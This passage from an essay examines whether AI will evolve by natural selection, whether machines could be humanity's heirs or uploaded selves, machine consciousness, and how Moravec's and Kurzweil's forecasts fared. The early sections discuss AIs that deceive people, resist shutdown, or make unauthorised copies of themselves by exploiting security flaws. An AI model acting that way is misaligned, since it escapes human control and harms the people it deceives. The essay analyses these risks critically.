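Another objection is that customers do the selecting, much as Butler suggested in 1863. Buyers may be breeders who act together without a plan. Boudry and Friederich find this fairly encouraging. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer, partly because passengers avoid dangerous airlines. The 1988 Lockerbie bombing exposed serious security failures at Pan Am, and the resulting settlements helped to bankrupt it.

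Hendrycks replies that competition also limits what buyers can choose. A firm that refuses to let AI do its work may lose to one that allows it, and some firms will replace the instruction "don't break the law" with "don't get caught breaking the law". Müller and colleagues add that an AI's usefulness trades off against how easily people can control it.

The comparison with airlines also overlooks that the people harmed may not be the buyers. Passengers care about safety because they would be in the crash, but a deceptive sales agent deceives customers, not the company that bought it. Buyers will tend to favour machines that are safe for buyers. Protecting everyone else usually takes regulation and liability law, which Boudry and Friederich themselves include among the things that can make competition compatible with safety.

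A few uncooperative developers could be enough to undo everyone else's restraint. Suppose one bold agent in ten belongs to a developer who doesn't retrain its successors. The next generation then contains 12 agents that score 0.6 and 168 that score 0.3 or less. If the high scorers keep leaving three faithful copies each while the others leave one, the high scorers will make up about two-thirds of the population three generations later. Deliberate design outweighed selection in the original example because every developer with bold agents retrained their successors. Dog breeders, by contrast, can tolerate a few irresponsible kennels because badly bred dogs don't usually take over the market.

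In what Müller and colleagues call an "ecosystem" scenario, selection arises from an open environment, without a breeder. Boudry and Friederich agree that AI systems competing in this way, with no human control over their reproduction, could gravely endanger human societies. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry takes this danger more seriously than the better-known argument that almost any intelligent system would seek power as a means to its goals. But he doubts that the danger is close, as the title of Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) indicates.

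Müller and colleagues answered in July 2026 that AI systems had already copied themselves without explicit prompting, and had made unauthorised copies by exploiting security flaws in other computers. They acknowledge that this copying isn't yet a result of evolution. Like most computer viruses, an escaped program that only makes exact copies of itself can't evolve, because evolution also requires variation. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, want regulators to have a measurable test for when a system can evolve. They would apply it to the whole system in which a model operates, since a model that can't reproduce by itself might be able to with help from surrounding software.

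### What selection would favour

Even if machines evolve by natural selection, the result needn't be what Moravec or Kurzweil expects. Hendrycks argues that selection tends to favour selfish systems, meaning ones whose behaviour spreads their own information, often at the expense of others. They don't need to intend this. A male lion that kills another male's cubs mates with their mother sooner, so genes for killing cubs spread faster than genes for being kind to all cubs. Similarly, an AI that deceives people or resists being switched off may leave more copies than one that doesn't.

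This definition of selfishness is broad. Hendrycks applies it to an AI that automates a task and leaves people jobless, even if the AI has no concept of a person. A power loom would also be selfish by that standard. He accepts that selfishness in this sense needn't involve seeking power or preserving oneself, so a prediction that AI will be selfish doesn't imply that it will try to dominate us, and that second claim needs separate evidence.

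*Instrumental succession* gives a reason for caution about that further claim. Natural selection shaped the goals of animals to serve reproduction, while AI systems were engineered, so it is a mistake to assume that they will behave like animals. This is a good objection to treating present systems as if they had evolved drives, but it is weaker against Hendrycks's forecast, which concerns what competition would do to AI over many generations.

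Hendrycks also considers whether evolution might make machines kind to us, since it has produced cooperation in many animals. Cooperation can evolve through reciprocity, but only while each side can offer the other something. It can also evolve through kinship. Under a rule worked out by the biologist W. D. Hamilton, a gene for helping others spreads when the benefit to them, multiplied by their relatedness to the helper, exceeds the loss to the helper. Machines would be much more closely related to each other than to us, so kinship would favour helping other machines. Groups whose members help one another can also outcompete less cooperative groups, but machines would have no reason to include people who contributed nothing.

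Hendrycks agrees with Moravec that cooperation could develop among machines, but expects it to exclude humans. Selection could therefore produce a stable and even decent society of machines without preserving the human values that Moravec's robots started with.

Kurzweil's forecast of ever-increasing intelligence doesn't follow from natural selection either. The statistician Ronald Fisher proved that average fitness never falls under selection if offspring exactly resemble their parents. In the example, faithful copying would raise the average number of successors from 1.8 to 2.33 in one generation. But fitness here means only leaving more successors. A small, cheap model that runs on a phone may spread further than the most intelligent model in the world, much as bacteria outnumber people.

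Selection might turn out better for us if people and machines succeeded or failed together. *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, examines whether humans and AI could become a single "evolutionary individual", as separate organisms did when complex cells first formed. Competition between such partnerships would favour machines that were good for their human partners, which would suit the merger Kurzweil predicts, but only while the humans contributed something. Hendrycks expects all-AI groups to do better than mixed ones once machines surpass us at every kind of thinking. Selection would then favour machines that dropped their human partners.

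## Whether the machines would be our descendants or ourselves

If competition favoured machines that no longer had human partners, humans might eventually die out, and Moravec could still say that humanity had continued. He might mean that the machines were our offspring, that they were our cultural heirs, or that some people alive today had survived as machines.

Moravec sometimes treats the choice between calling the machines our descendants and calling them ourselves as a matter of taste. In the abstract of his 1993 essay, he writes that, "depending on your point of view", humanity will have produced "a worthy successor" or "transformed itself into something quite new". But a point of view is not enough to settle the question, because a machine could be an heir without being either anyone's offspring or a person who had survived.

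### Offspring and heirs

Adoption shows that people can have heirs who are not their biological offspring. An adopted girl gets her genes from one couple and her language, habits and perhaps her house from another, and she is no less the second couple's daughter. Moravec could take this as a precedent for mind children, although the girl was a human baby who cried, smiled and learned to talk much as a birth child would have. In Metanexus' *H-: Wrestling with Transhumanism*, the literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles doubts that feelings which evolved around biological reproduction would transfer smoothly to machines created in an entirely different way. She contrasts Moravec's proud parents with the humans in Philip K. Dick's novel *Do Androids Dream of Electric Sheep?*, who keep their highly intelligent androids as slaves.

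The fact that we made the machines, or grew fond of them, doesn't establish that they are our offspring or our heirs. Some Japanese owners of Sony's robot dogs have held temple funerals for them, but people are fond of real dogs too, and real dogs aren't our offspring. Spaniels exist only because humans bred dogs for thousands of years, yet every spaniel descends from wolves. A dog isn't much of an heir either, because it can learn to follow a pointing finger but doesn't teach its puppies to point.

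Every chess program inherits something from people, but the amount varies. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, relied partly on openings and rules of thumb that grandmasters had helped to supply. AlphaZero, which DeepMind announced twenty years later, started with only the rules and learned by playing against itself. It played better than any human ever had, while using almost nothing from earlier human play. A civilisation of machines could likewise keep a few basics of human culture and work out the rest for itself.

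Language models are more plausible heirs because they have learned from an enormous amount of human writing, including recipes, jokes and prejudices, and can use much of it. Developers train some new models partly on what older ones produce, so some of this inheritance passes to another generation. But it includes only what somebody wrote down, which leaves out most of what a good carpenter knows. And a model that can argue fluently for either side of a moral dispute has learned what people value without necessarily valuing it. Moravec hoped that robots would share our goals, but in *The Universal Robot* he also predicts that they will "slowly develop a volition and purposes of their own". Grown children also develop their own purposes, and we still count them as heirs if they reject half of what their parents taught them, but a machine that rejected nearly all of what it learned from us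 would be more like a replacement than an heir.

### Lineage and species

In biology, a lineage is a line of populations, each descended by reproduction from the one before. The best-known definition of a species, from the ornithologist Ernst Mayr, is a group of populations whose members can breed with one another but not with outsiders. Other biologists define a species as the smallest group with a common ancestry and a distinguishing inherited trait, or as a lineage that evolves separately from other lineages.

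No machine belongs to *Homo sapiens* on any of these definitions, because it can't have children with us and had no human parents. An older approach sorts organisms by their form, but biologists now treat resemblance as evidence of descent and disregard it when it misleads, as a dolphin's fishlike shape does. The philosopher David Hull argued that a species is a historical entity, so an animal on another planet could match a tiger in every detail without being one. By the same reasoning, a robot that nobody could tell from a person would not be human in the biologist's sense.

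Uploading wouldn't change this. Unlike a woman's daughter, a computer running a copy of the woman's mind doesn't belong to the human lineage. Merger is harder to classify, since a person with an artificial hip is still a member of the species, and there's no obvious number of implants at which that would change. Leithauser (1989), in *No Loyalty to DNA*, a *New Yorker* review of *Mind Children*, thought that Moravec was in effect asking readers "to transform our taxonomy at the roots".

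Moravec can accept all this, because his argument doesn't require the machines to be *Homo sapiens*, and because species membership may not be what people most want to preserve. For example, a man who learned that his wife of thirty years belonged to another species would be shocked, but he would still have his wife.

### The robot surgeon and pattern identity

Moravec wanted to live in the machine future himself. *Dualism Through Reductionism* (Moravec, 1986) describes an operation for uploading a mind, and *Mind Children* made a later version famous.

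The patient lies awake, with only the skull anaesthetised, beside a computer that has no program to run. A robot surgeon scans a clump of about a hundred neurons, writes a program that imitates them, and feeds it the same signals the neurons receive. Once the outputs match, the surgeon hands the patient a button that switches from the neurons to the simulation. The patient presses and releases it a few times and should notice no difference. The surgeon then makes the switch permanent, removes the neurons, and starts on the next clump. By the end, the skull is empty and the patient is running on the computer, ready for a new body, without having lost consciousness or even a train of thought.

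A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, so the surgeon would have to do this about 860 million times. At one clump a second, the operation would take 27 years. In the version in *After Life*, Moravec speeds up the operation by giving the surgeon a hand covered in microscopic instruments, and the hand works down through the brain in layers.

The button is less reassuring than it seems, because if the simulation sends the rest of the brain exactly the signals that the neurons would have sent, the patient will say that all is well, whatever the patient is feeling. John Searle, a philosopher at Berkeley, described such a case in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992). He imagined a patient who goes blind as silicon chips replace his brain, tries to say so, and hears his own voice calmly describing a red object.

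The philosopher David Chalmers answered this kind of case in a 1995 paper on fading qualia ("qualia" are the felt qualities of experience). If experience faded during the operation, then halfway through, the patient would see a faint pink while sincerely believing it was bright red. The patient would be wrong about every other sensation too, with no fault in reasoning or attention to explain it. Chalmers finds it much more plausible that the experience stays the same. Searle's panicking patient is even stranger, because the combined brain and computer do just what the healthy brain would have done, so no activity in them could be the panic. The argument is strong if a computer can imitate everything that matters in a neuron, but some biologically minded critics deny that it can.

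If the computer is conscious, Moravec argues, it is also the patient. He holds a view he calls pattern identity, that a person is a pattern of information and survives wherever that pattern continues. "If the process is preserved, I am preserved," he writes. "The rest is mere jelly." He contrasts this with body identity, the view that a person is a particular lump of matter.

His 1986 essay offers three other routes into the machine for people who dislike surgery.

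| Route | Where the machine gets the pattern | What happens to the brain |
|---|---|---|
| Robot surgeon | Scans of one clump of neurons after another | The surgeon removes it piece by piece |
| Single scan | One scan of the whole brain | It may survive, with somebody still in it |
| Worn computer | Years of watching, listening and perhaps recording brainwaves | It dies in the ordinary way |
| Cable between the two halves of the brain | The messages that pass between them | It fades with age while the computer takes over its work |

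The worn computer is the least convincing of Moravec's methods for transferring a mind. He defines a person as the pattern and process in the head and body, but the device learns mainly from the person's outward behavior. Although he imagines it fooling the wearer's friends on the phone, very different processes can produce the same phone call. People have trained chatbots on a dead parent's messages, and this doesn't give them evidence that the parent is still alive.

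Kurzweil defends a slower version of the operation. In his 2001 essay he compares himself to the pattern water makes as it rushes past rocks in a stream, since the molecules of his body are always changing too. People with electronic implants for deafness or Parkinson's disease are clearly still themselves. Another implant wouldn't change that, nor would the next, and eventually no original tissue would remain. But Kurzweil also imagines that somebody scans him in his sleep, starts up the copy, and tells him his old brain is no longer needed. He wouldn't agree to die. Yet gradual replacement ends with the same machine as the scan, and he admits that this leaves him with a dilemma.

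Moravec's surgeon aims to reproduce the patient exactly, whereas Kurzweil expects the machine part in his merger to grow until it is far larger than the biological part. Strictly speaking, a pattern that has grown a thousand times larger is no longer the same pattern. An adult isn't the same pattern as the infant she grew from either, so Kurzweil needs a looser relation than sameness of pattern, one that allows for growth.

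### The duplicate problem

In Moravec's story, the surgeon removes the dead brain cells through a suction tube. If the surgeon instead kept the cells alive and reassembled them in another skull, two people would wake up, each remembering the walk into the operating room. Nothing would have changed in the computer, so it would be odd if the patient's survival there depended on what the surgeon did with the cells.

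Moravec imagines a machine that scans a traveller, takes the body apart, and sends the description to two receivers, each of which builds a copy. He insists that both copies are the traveller. He argues that a sentence printed in thousands of books is still one sentence, and that it survives until the last copy is gone. On this view, killing one of the travellers the instant they arrive would destroy nobody, but killing one after a year would be murder, because by then the two would have become different people. He thinks it is about as hard to say exactly when this happens as to say when a fetus becomes a person. He also thinks a recent backup should comfort anyone in danger, and he attributes any remaining terror to instincts that evolved when everyone had only one copy.

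The comparison with a sentence works for the travellers' knowledge but less well for their experiences. If one of them burns a hand, the other doesn't feel the pain. The travellers also can't both be the person who stepped into the transmitter, because two things that are each identical to a third must be identical to each other, and the travellers soon won't be.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit argues that identity isn't what matters in survival. He imagines that surgeons transplant the two halves of his brain into two bodies, and that both patients wake up with his memories and character. He can't be both of them, and there's no reason why he should be one and not the other, so he is neither. Yet he would have survived if only one transplant had worked, and the success of the second can't have made things as bad as death. Parfit concludes that what matters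 is psychological connection, which can hold between one person now and two people later.

Parfit measures connection by links such as remembering an experience or carrying out an intention. Two people at different times are strongly connected if they have at least half as many links between them as an ordinary person has from one day to the next. They are continuous if a chain of strong connections joins them, even when the two ends have little in common. Moravec expects uploads to swap memories freely, until most of what each remembers happened to someone else. Suppose an upload replaces a tenth of its remaining original memories every year. It changes very little from one day to the next, so the chain never breaks, but after fifty years it has about half a percent of the memories it started with. Parfit thinks connection and continuity both matter, and this upload would have continuity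 with its original self but almost no connection to it.

Chalmers is more cautious, and in a 2010 paper on the singularity he gives an argument on each side. If a scan leaves the original person unharmed, the upload seems to be someone else, and killing the original afterwards wouldn't make the upload that person. On the other hand, if engineers replace one percent of a brain each month for a hundred months, the person seems to survive each step, and therefore the whole process. Arguments made of small steps can mislead, since similar reasoning would show that removing grains one at a time never destroys a heap. But continuous consciousness would give the person something that a heap lacks, and Chalmers regards gradual uploading as the safest kind.

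The practical questions remain open. Searle asked what would happen if he made a million copies of himself: "Are they all me? Who gets to vote?" He also asked who would own his house and who would be married to his wife. Moravec suggests that voters on Earth might let an emigrant leave behind one copy, altered to prefer staying, while a bolder version goes into space. By his own standard, the two would be different people from the start, because someone had edited them to want different things.

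### Searle against Kurzweil

Searle raised his question in a review of *The Age of Spiritual Machines* in The New York Review of Books in April 1999. His main objection was that the copies might not be conscious at all. He had argued since 1980 that running a program can't by itself produce understanding. In his best-known example, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and uses a rule book to answer questions in Chinese, perfectly but without understanding his answers. Searle adapted this example to chess in the review because Kurzweil had written about Deep Blue. A man who had never heard of chess could win games by looking up meaningless symbols in a book, and Searle argued that Deep Blue did much the same thing very fast.

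Searle accused Kurzweil of confusing a simulation with the real thing. A perfect computer model of a stomach won't digest a pizza, and he saw no reason to expect a perfect model of a brain to feel anything. He thought an artificial brain made of other materials could be conscious if it had the same power to cause consciousness that neurons have, but that manipulating symbols doesn't guarantee that power.

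Kurzweil's reply appeared in The New York Review of Books that May. He wrote that a properly designed artificial stomach would digest the pizza, and that he had in mind a "functionally equivalent re-creation" of the brain. He added that the man in the room is only one component, and wrote, "I understand English, but none of my neurons do." Searle answered that "functionally equivalent" obscures the question, since a pocket calculator is equivalent to him in the answers it gives but doesn't go through his conscious steps in reaching them.

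Searle is right that the phrase is ambiguous and that good answers don't prove an inner life. But Kurzweil makes a good point about neurons. Searle replies that the whole room has no better way than the man of getting from symbols to meanings, which mostly restates what he set out to show. He also couldn't say which powers of the brain cause consciousness. His most telling remark is about gradual replacement. An implant for the deaf sends real currents into real nerves, so Kurzweil is no longer relying on the claim that we are software when he appeals to implants. The same is true of Moravec's surgery, in which the simulation is wired into living tissue until the surgeon disconnects it at the last moment.

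Moravec (1999), in *Letter re. John Searle's review of Ray Kurzweil, April 8, 1999*, estimated that the man in Searle's Chinese room would need some 50,000 years of work and billions of notes to produce one second of intelligent conversation. He thought it unsurprising that the understanding should be in the notes rather than the man. Searle had said that a computer's symbols have meaning only for the people who interpret them. Moravec replied that a machine able to attribute beliefs and feelings to others could also attribute them to itself, and would then need no outside interpreter.

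The problem with this reply is that it would make the surgeon unnecessary. Moravec accepts that, under a sufficiently complicated interpretation, the jostling particles of a rock contain a conscious mind. If so, some rock already contains the rest of your life. He answers that such interpretations are too complex for anybody to use, so we couldn't communicate with those minds. That would explain why your friends might want you in a computer, where they could talk to you, but not why you would want to be in one.

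### Whether consciousness requires life

The dispute has revived since machines began to converse well. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, Seth (2025), a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, defends the view that only living things are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. He distinguishes intelligence, which is what a system can do, from consciousness, which is whether being that system feels like anything. Franklin's account of mind as whatever chooses the next action concerns only intelligence. Seth thinks people confuse the two because we know we are conscious and believe we are intelligent. To three familiar biases about human specialness he adds a fourth influence, the temptation to think we are on the brink of a Kurzweilian singularity.

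Seth challenges computational functionalism, the view that the right computation is enough for consciousness, whatever carries it out. Computation in the standard sense, which Alan Turing defined in 1936, is a sequence of steps whose order matters but whose timing doesn't. Moravec relies on this when he gives his uploads a speed control that lets them think a thousand times faster. But brains also depend on precise timing, continuous electric fields and chemicals that drift between cells. A digital computer can generally only approximate these, and Seth argues that consciousness may depend on some of them, or on the way living things keep themselves alive.

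If he's right, Chalmers's argument about fading experience fails at its first step, because no program could do everything a neuron does. But the approximation might be good enough. Nobody has shown that consciousness depends on the features a computer leaves out, and brains are noisy enough that a small error in one cell often makes no difference.

The published replies to Seth raise different objections. Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, welcomes a biological approach but thinks Seth is probably wrong to build it on predictive processing, the theory that the brain works by predicting its own inputs. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, points out that most of the properties Seth discusses may not be unique to living things. *Diverse Intelligence* cites hybrids of evolved and engineered material as a reason to doubt that anyone can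 draw a convincing line between things that could be conscious and things that could not. *Steam-engine naturalism* objects to Seth's attempt to "refute the possibility of artificial consciousness", but that overstates his claim, since he thinks conscious AI is unlikely on the present path and more plausible if machines become more like brains or living things.

A comment in the LessWrong discussion *Contra Anil Seth on AI Consciousness* responds to the old argument that simulating a brain would not produce consciousness, just as simulating a hurricane gets no one wet. A simulated calculator really does add, so the argument works only if consciousness is more like weather than arithmetic, which is the point in dispute.

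Moravec could accept Kleiner's objection, since he never expected his successors to remain purely electronic. In *After Life*, he predicts that robots will eventually be made of a mixture of substances, "including, where appropriate, living biological materials". Such machines might satisfy Seth, even if no data centre in 2026 does.

### What continues if the machines feel nothing

Suppose the machines keep our music, extend our mathematics and spread across the galaxy, but none of them ever feels anything. Somebody who thinks knowledge is worth having for its own sake could still say that something valuable had continued, but for somebody who thinks the good of music lies in the experience of hearing it, nothing that matters would have continued.

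Whether the machines are conscious matters more for some of the three kinds of continuation than for others. An unconscious machine could carry on our culture in the limited way a library does. It couldn't be a person who had survived, at least not in a sense that would give anyone a reason to have their mind transferred to a machine. Conscious machines would keep experience going even if they were neither our descendants nor copies of us, though they might be miserable, or so unlike us that we couldn't tell whether they were.

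We can't settle the matter by asking the machines. Kurzweil expected machines to insist that they were conscious, and people gradually to believe them. He also told Searle that objective measurement can't penetrate subjective experience. If so, people could come to believe the machines without anyone having found out whether they were conscious. The problem is worse with language models, because they learned to talk about feelings from people who had them. A person near death might still reasonably take a chance on being uploaded, having little to lose. But if the whole species uploaded and the procedure failed to preserve them, the uploads would still report that it had worked.

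### Hayles on the body

Hayles thinks the mistake comes earlier, in the idea that a person could be information at all. In *How We Became Posthuman*, she traces it to the 1940s, when engineers defined information in a way that ignored what carried it. That definition was useful for telephone lines, but it then became easy to imagine information as "a kind of bodiless fluid" that could flow from one container to another without loss. The robot surgeon's operation depends on such a transfer. She calls the operation the Moravec test, a successor to Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for human in typed conversation. In her view, both tests leave out the body, although how a creature thinks depends on the kind of body it has. *Self and Skin*, a later essay on her work, quotes her first reaction to the surgeon, "a roboticist's dream that struck me as a nightmare".

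In *Narratives of Artificial Life*, Hayles compares Moravec with his former roommate Rodney Brooks, whose laboratory at MIT built the can-collecting robot Herbert. Brooks stayed up one night to watch Moravec's robot, which stopped every few feet to update its map and took hours to cross a room. He thought that a cockroach could do the same in a fraction of the time with far less computing power. He came to believe that moving about in the world is the essential achievement and that consciousness is a "cheap trick" that evolution added late. According to Hayles, Moravec considers consciousness the essence of a human being and wants to preserve it intact.

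That isn't quite fair to Moravec, who spent his career trying to make machines see and move and thought that reasoning was about a millionth of the problem. His definition of a person includes processes in the body as well as the head. In *Pigs in Cyberspace*, Moravec (1992) says outright that a human mind needs a body, or at least the illusion of one. People who float in a dark, silent tank begin to hallucinate within about twelve hours, so an upload would need a simulated body in a simulated world. He estimates that a mind would fit into 10¹⁵ bits and that the body and its surroundings would take a thousand times as much. The parts Hayles accuses him of throwing away would therefore take up 99.9 percent of the storage for an uploaded human.

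Moravec can therefore reply that the surgeon should also copy whatever the body contributes to thought. Hayles would say that this still treats the body as information, which returns the argument to Searle's pizza example. But Moravec's own concession damages his case more than her criticism does. In an economy of programs that trade for memory and computing time, he writes, an upload with a simulated body would be like somebody in a deep-sea diving suit among acrobatic dolphins. To support itself, it would drop first the body and then the parts of the mind that interpret the senses, and then buy faster replacements for its innermost thought processes. The resulting bodiless mind "could in no sense be considered any longer human".

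This second operation also proceeds by small steps, but the person doesn't survive it, even if identity lies in the pattern. The surgeon replaces each clump with something that does the same job, while the upload replaces each part with something that does a different job better. The pattern that was supposed to be the person is gradually lost because it isn't useful enough to keep. Moravec had already accepted this in 1986, when he wrote that "it makes no ultimate difference" whether machines carry on our heritage alone or alongside copies of ourselves, since the same pressures would eventually make them indistinguishable. On that view, uploading might still give somebody a few extra centuries, but their remote successor would be the one the machines were going to produce anyway.

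## How the forecasts drawn from evolution turned out

Machines have to match what people can do before they can either replace people or merge with them. Moravec and Kurzweil both predicted when this would happen, and by late 2026 many of their dates had passed or were close. They based some dates on the falling price of computing and others on the history of animals, so we can check which gave more accurate predictions.

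### A million PDP-10s

Moravec (1978), in *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine*, measured computing power by how many different things a device might do next. If it can move to any of N equally likely states in time t, its power in bits per second is

log₂ N / t

A rock has a power of zero because it never does anything unexpected. The PDP-10 carried out a million instructions a second, each chosen from about 2²⁷ possibilities, which gives 27 million bits per second. Moravec lowered this to about 10 million because different sequences of instructions often have the same result. He put the brain at 40 billion neurons, each able to switch a thousand times a second, for a total of 40 trillion bits per second. That is four million times the computer's power, though he described the ratio as about a million.

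The figure of a thousand bits per second for each neuron is doubtful because it assumes that a neuron is as likely to fire as not in each thousandth of a second, while many neurons in the cortex fire only about once a second on average. Moravec noted that a fuller formula gives lower values when the odds are unequal. By that formula, a neuron firing once a second carries about 11 bits per second, and 40 billion of them would match only about 46,000 PDP-10s.

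He checked his figure using the eye. A typical computer took about two minutes to imitate one basic operation of the retina, so it could do 30 an hour. He estimated that the visual cortex does the equivalent of 10,000 a second, which he gave as 3 million an hour. The computer was therefore 100,000 times too slow for vision. Since the visual cortex is about a tenth of the brain, a whole brain would again need a million computers.

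However, 10,000 a second is 36 million an hour. Correcting this error makes the computer 1.2 million times too slow for vision and 12 million times too slow for the whole brain. The two methods still agree to within a factor of about three, which is good for estimates this rough, but neither gives a million.

In 1978, supercomputers equivalent to a million PDP-10s would have cost about a hundred billion dollars. Moravec expected prices to keep falling tenfold every five years, which would bring the cost down to ten million dollars by the end of the century. At that rate, needing 12 million PDP-10s instead of one million would have delayed the date by only about five years. This is one reason rough estimates of the brain's computing power can still produce useful dates when growth is exponential.

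### The pace of animal evolution

Even with enough computing power, someone still has to write the program, and Moravec used evolution to judge how hard that would be. By his dates, evolution took about 300 million years to get from the first neurons to worms, another 300 million to reach the simplest vertebrates, and 300 million more to reach humans. Technology had electronic switches by 1920, computers by 1950 and "semi-intelligent machines" by 1980. Adding one more thirty-year step, he predicted "truly smart machines by 2010".

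The argument depends on pairing each machine with the right animal, and Moravec later changed his mind about one of the pairs. The 1978 schedule matches the machines of 1980 with simple vertebrates. But Moravec (2000), in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, called the 1980 version of his robot cart "sluglike" because it took five hours to cover 30 metres. If the machines of 1980 were at the stage of slugs and worms, then by the same reasoning machines would reach the stage of simple vertebrates in 2010 and that of humans in 2040.

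Moravec's 2000 essay repeats the comparison with numbers, setting the neurons in the largest nervous systems beside the bits of memory in large computers. Early worms with a few hundred neurons matched the relay machines of 1940, and the first fish, with perhaps 100,000, matched the computers of 1955. Computers gained about as much in each decade as nervous systems had in a hundred million years, so he concluded that we were "re-evolving mind" at ten million times the original speed. He expected 100 billion bits, one for each human neuron, to be standard in computers by about 2005. A typical new PC that year had less than a tenth of that. Phones with 12 gigabytes of memory now have about 100 billion bits, but that isn't evidence that they are as intelligent as people.

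Moravec also argued that intelligence can't be very hard to produce, because it evolved separately in octopuses, crows, elephants and whales. This is a better argument than the timetable, since it doesn't depend on matching dates. But all these animals inherited nerve cells from a common ancestor, so we can't use their history to judge how hard the earliest steps were. It is also weak evidence about the last steps, because only humans went on to do algebra.

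### Why the estimates rose

A million PDP-10s would perform about 10¹² instructions per second. Moravec raised the requirement tenfold in each of the next two decades.

| Year | Operations per second for a whole brain | Method | When a cheap machine would have them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | 10¹² | Number of neurons and how fast they can switch | By 2000 |
| 1988 | 10¹³ | The retina's work, multiplied by 10,000 | About 2030 |
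| 1998 | 10¹⁴ | The retina's work, multiplied by 100,000 | The 2020s |

Moravec's later estimates, in his 1991 essay, which repeats the figure from *Mind Children*, and in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), start from the same measurement of the retina. The retina detects edges and movement at a million points, about ten times a second. A robot's vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second).

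Moravec changed how he scaled up from the retina to the brain. By the 1998 figures, the brain has 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina but 100,000 times its volume. Scaling by neurons would have given 10¹² again. The 1988 multiplier lies halfway between these two ratios on a logarithmic scale, and in 1998 Moravec used volume alone. No new discovery about the brain forced the change, so the spread from 10¹² to 10¹⁴ is a fair indication of the method's uncertainty.

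Moravec thought chess supported the higher figure. Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov in 1997, did the work of a 3-million-MIPS computer, a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain. He found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But nobody had measured that fraction, and if his estimate had been ten times lower, the fraction would have been a third, which would have sounded plausible too.

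Moravec's estimate of the computing power required rose between 1988 and 1998, but he forecast an earlier date for a cheap machine that could supply it. He had previously assumed that computing improves a thousandfold every twenty years, which means doubling every two years. By the late 1990s it seemed to be doubling every year, and he assumed the faster rate would continue.

### What a thousand dollars buys

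Moravec expected humanlike machines to make economic sense when their "brains" cost about $1,000, and Kurzweil used the same price. Kurzweil's 2001 essay put a brain's capacity at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second and predicted that $1,000 would buy that much computing around 2023. By 2005 he had halved the capacity estimate and moved the date to about 2020. The right test of both men's forecasts is therefore how much computing a dollar buys, not how powerful the world's largest computer is.

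Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that at the end of 2025 the average dollar spent on AI chips bought 1.4 × 10¹² bit-operations per second. This measure counts each operation once for every bit in the numbers it handles. AI systems often use 8-bit numbers, so dividing by eight gives 1.75 × 10¹¹ operations per second per dollar.

| | Moravec (1998) | Kurzweil (2005) |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per second for a brain | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁶ |
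| Cost in AI chips at the end of 2025 | About $570 | About $57,000 |
| Forecast date for $1,000 | The 2020s | About 2020 |
| Date by this measure | About the start of 2025 | About 2036, if prices keep falling at the same rate |

By this measure, Moravec's forecast was right and Kurzweil's will be about sixteen years late. Adjusting for inflation reduces that delay by less than two years, since $1,000 was worth more in 2005 than it is now.

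The measure is generous in some ways, since it uses the chips' theoretical peak speed and leaves out the rest of the computer. Moravec also meant instructions on a general-purpose machine, and an ordinary desktop processor still reaches less than a hundredth of his 100 million MIPS. But neural networks mostly need enormous numbers of simple multiplications, and AI chips are designed to do these. With 32-bit numbers, hardware matching his estimate for the brain would have cost about $2,300 and would fall to $1,000 around 2028, still within the decade he forecast.

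Kurzweil and Moravec both expected computing per dollar to grow faster than it has. Epoch AI finds that performance per dollar has risen by about 49 percent a year since 2023, doubling every 1.7 years. *Trends in GPU price-performance*, an earlier Epoch AI study of graphics processors, found a doubling time of 2.46 years. Moravec had allowed two or three decades to close the gap, so his date held despite the slower growth. Kurzweil's forecast required a hundred times as much computing per dollar, which would take less than seven more years with yearly doubling but takes more than eleven at the recent pace.

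The world's total supply of AI computing has grown much faster than performance per dollar, because companies have also been spending more. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If a dollar buys 1.5 times as much computing power each year, spending must have grown by roughly two-thirds a year, which accounts for more than half of the growth on a logarithmic scale.

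The growth rate fell, whereas Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns predicts that it should rise. But three years are too few to refute a law about centuries, especially since companies rushed to buy chips in 2023 after ChatGPT's success. Epoch AI also warns that any further slowdown since 2024 could be a lull between generations of chips.

### The Turing test

Kurzweil did much better with the Turing test. In 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a machine would pass by 2029, and he has kept to that date. In their test, three judges each spend two hours questioning the machine and two hours questioning each of three people. In 2025, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, ran a much easier version with five-minute conversations. When they told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play a particular kind of person, judges comparing it with a real person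 chose it as the human 73 percent of the time. Machines may still fail the harder test, but 2029 no longer looks like a bold forecast.

Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy the computing power of a human brain several years before software enabled machines to hold a convincing conversation. Instead, machines could converse convincingly while a $1,000 computer with the power he attributed to the brain was still more than a decade away. If his estimate of the brain's computing power is right, machines didn't need cheap brain-scale hardware to talk like people. If it is a hundred times too high, as Moravec's figures imply, his date for conversation held up even though he was wrong about the hardware.

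Users also didn't need to own the hardware. A model runs in a data centre that millions of people share, so each of them can pay a small part of the cost of a $57,000 machine. Moravec missed this in 1998, when he thought AI would have to wait for affordable computers because nobody would tie up a twenty-million-dollar machine "to develop one ersatz-human" when real humans were available for less. By the end of 2025, companies were spending about $60 billion a quarter on AI chips.

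Moravec pointed out that animals have to learn individually, whereas one machine can copy what another has learned. He predicted that large computers "at the factory", perhaps a thousand times as powerful as the ones in robots, would do the training and pass on the results. This is close to how companies now build language models. Copying also lets the cost of developing one artificial mind be spread over all its copies.

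### Lizard, mouse, monkey, human

Moravec's most detailed forecast was about "universal robots", machines that could do almost any physical job with the right program. He expected four generations, each lasting about a decade. The dates below are from Moravec (1995), *Bodies, Robots, Minds*, and the computing power figures are from the 2000 essay, which raised the requirements three- to fivefold.

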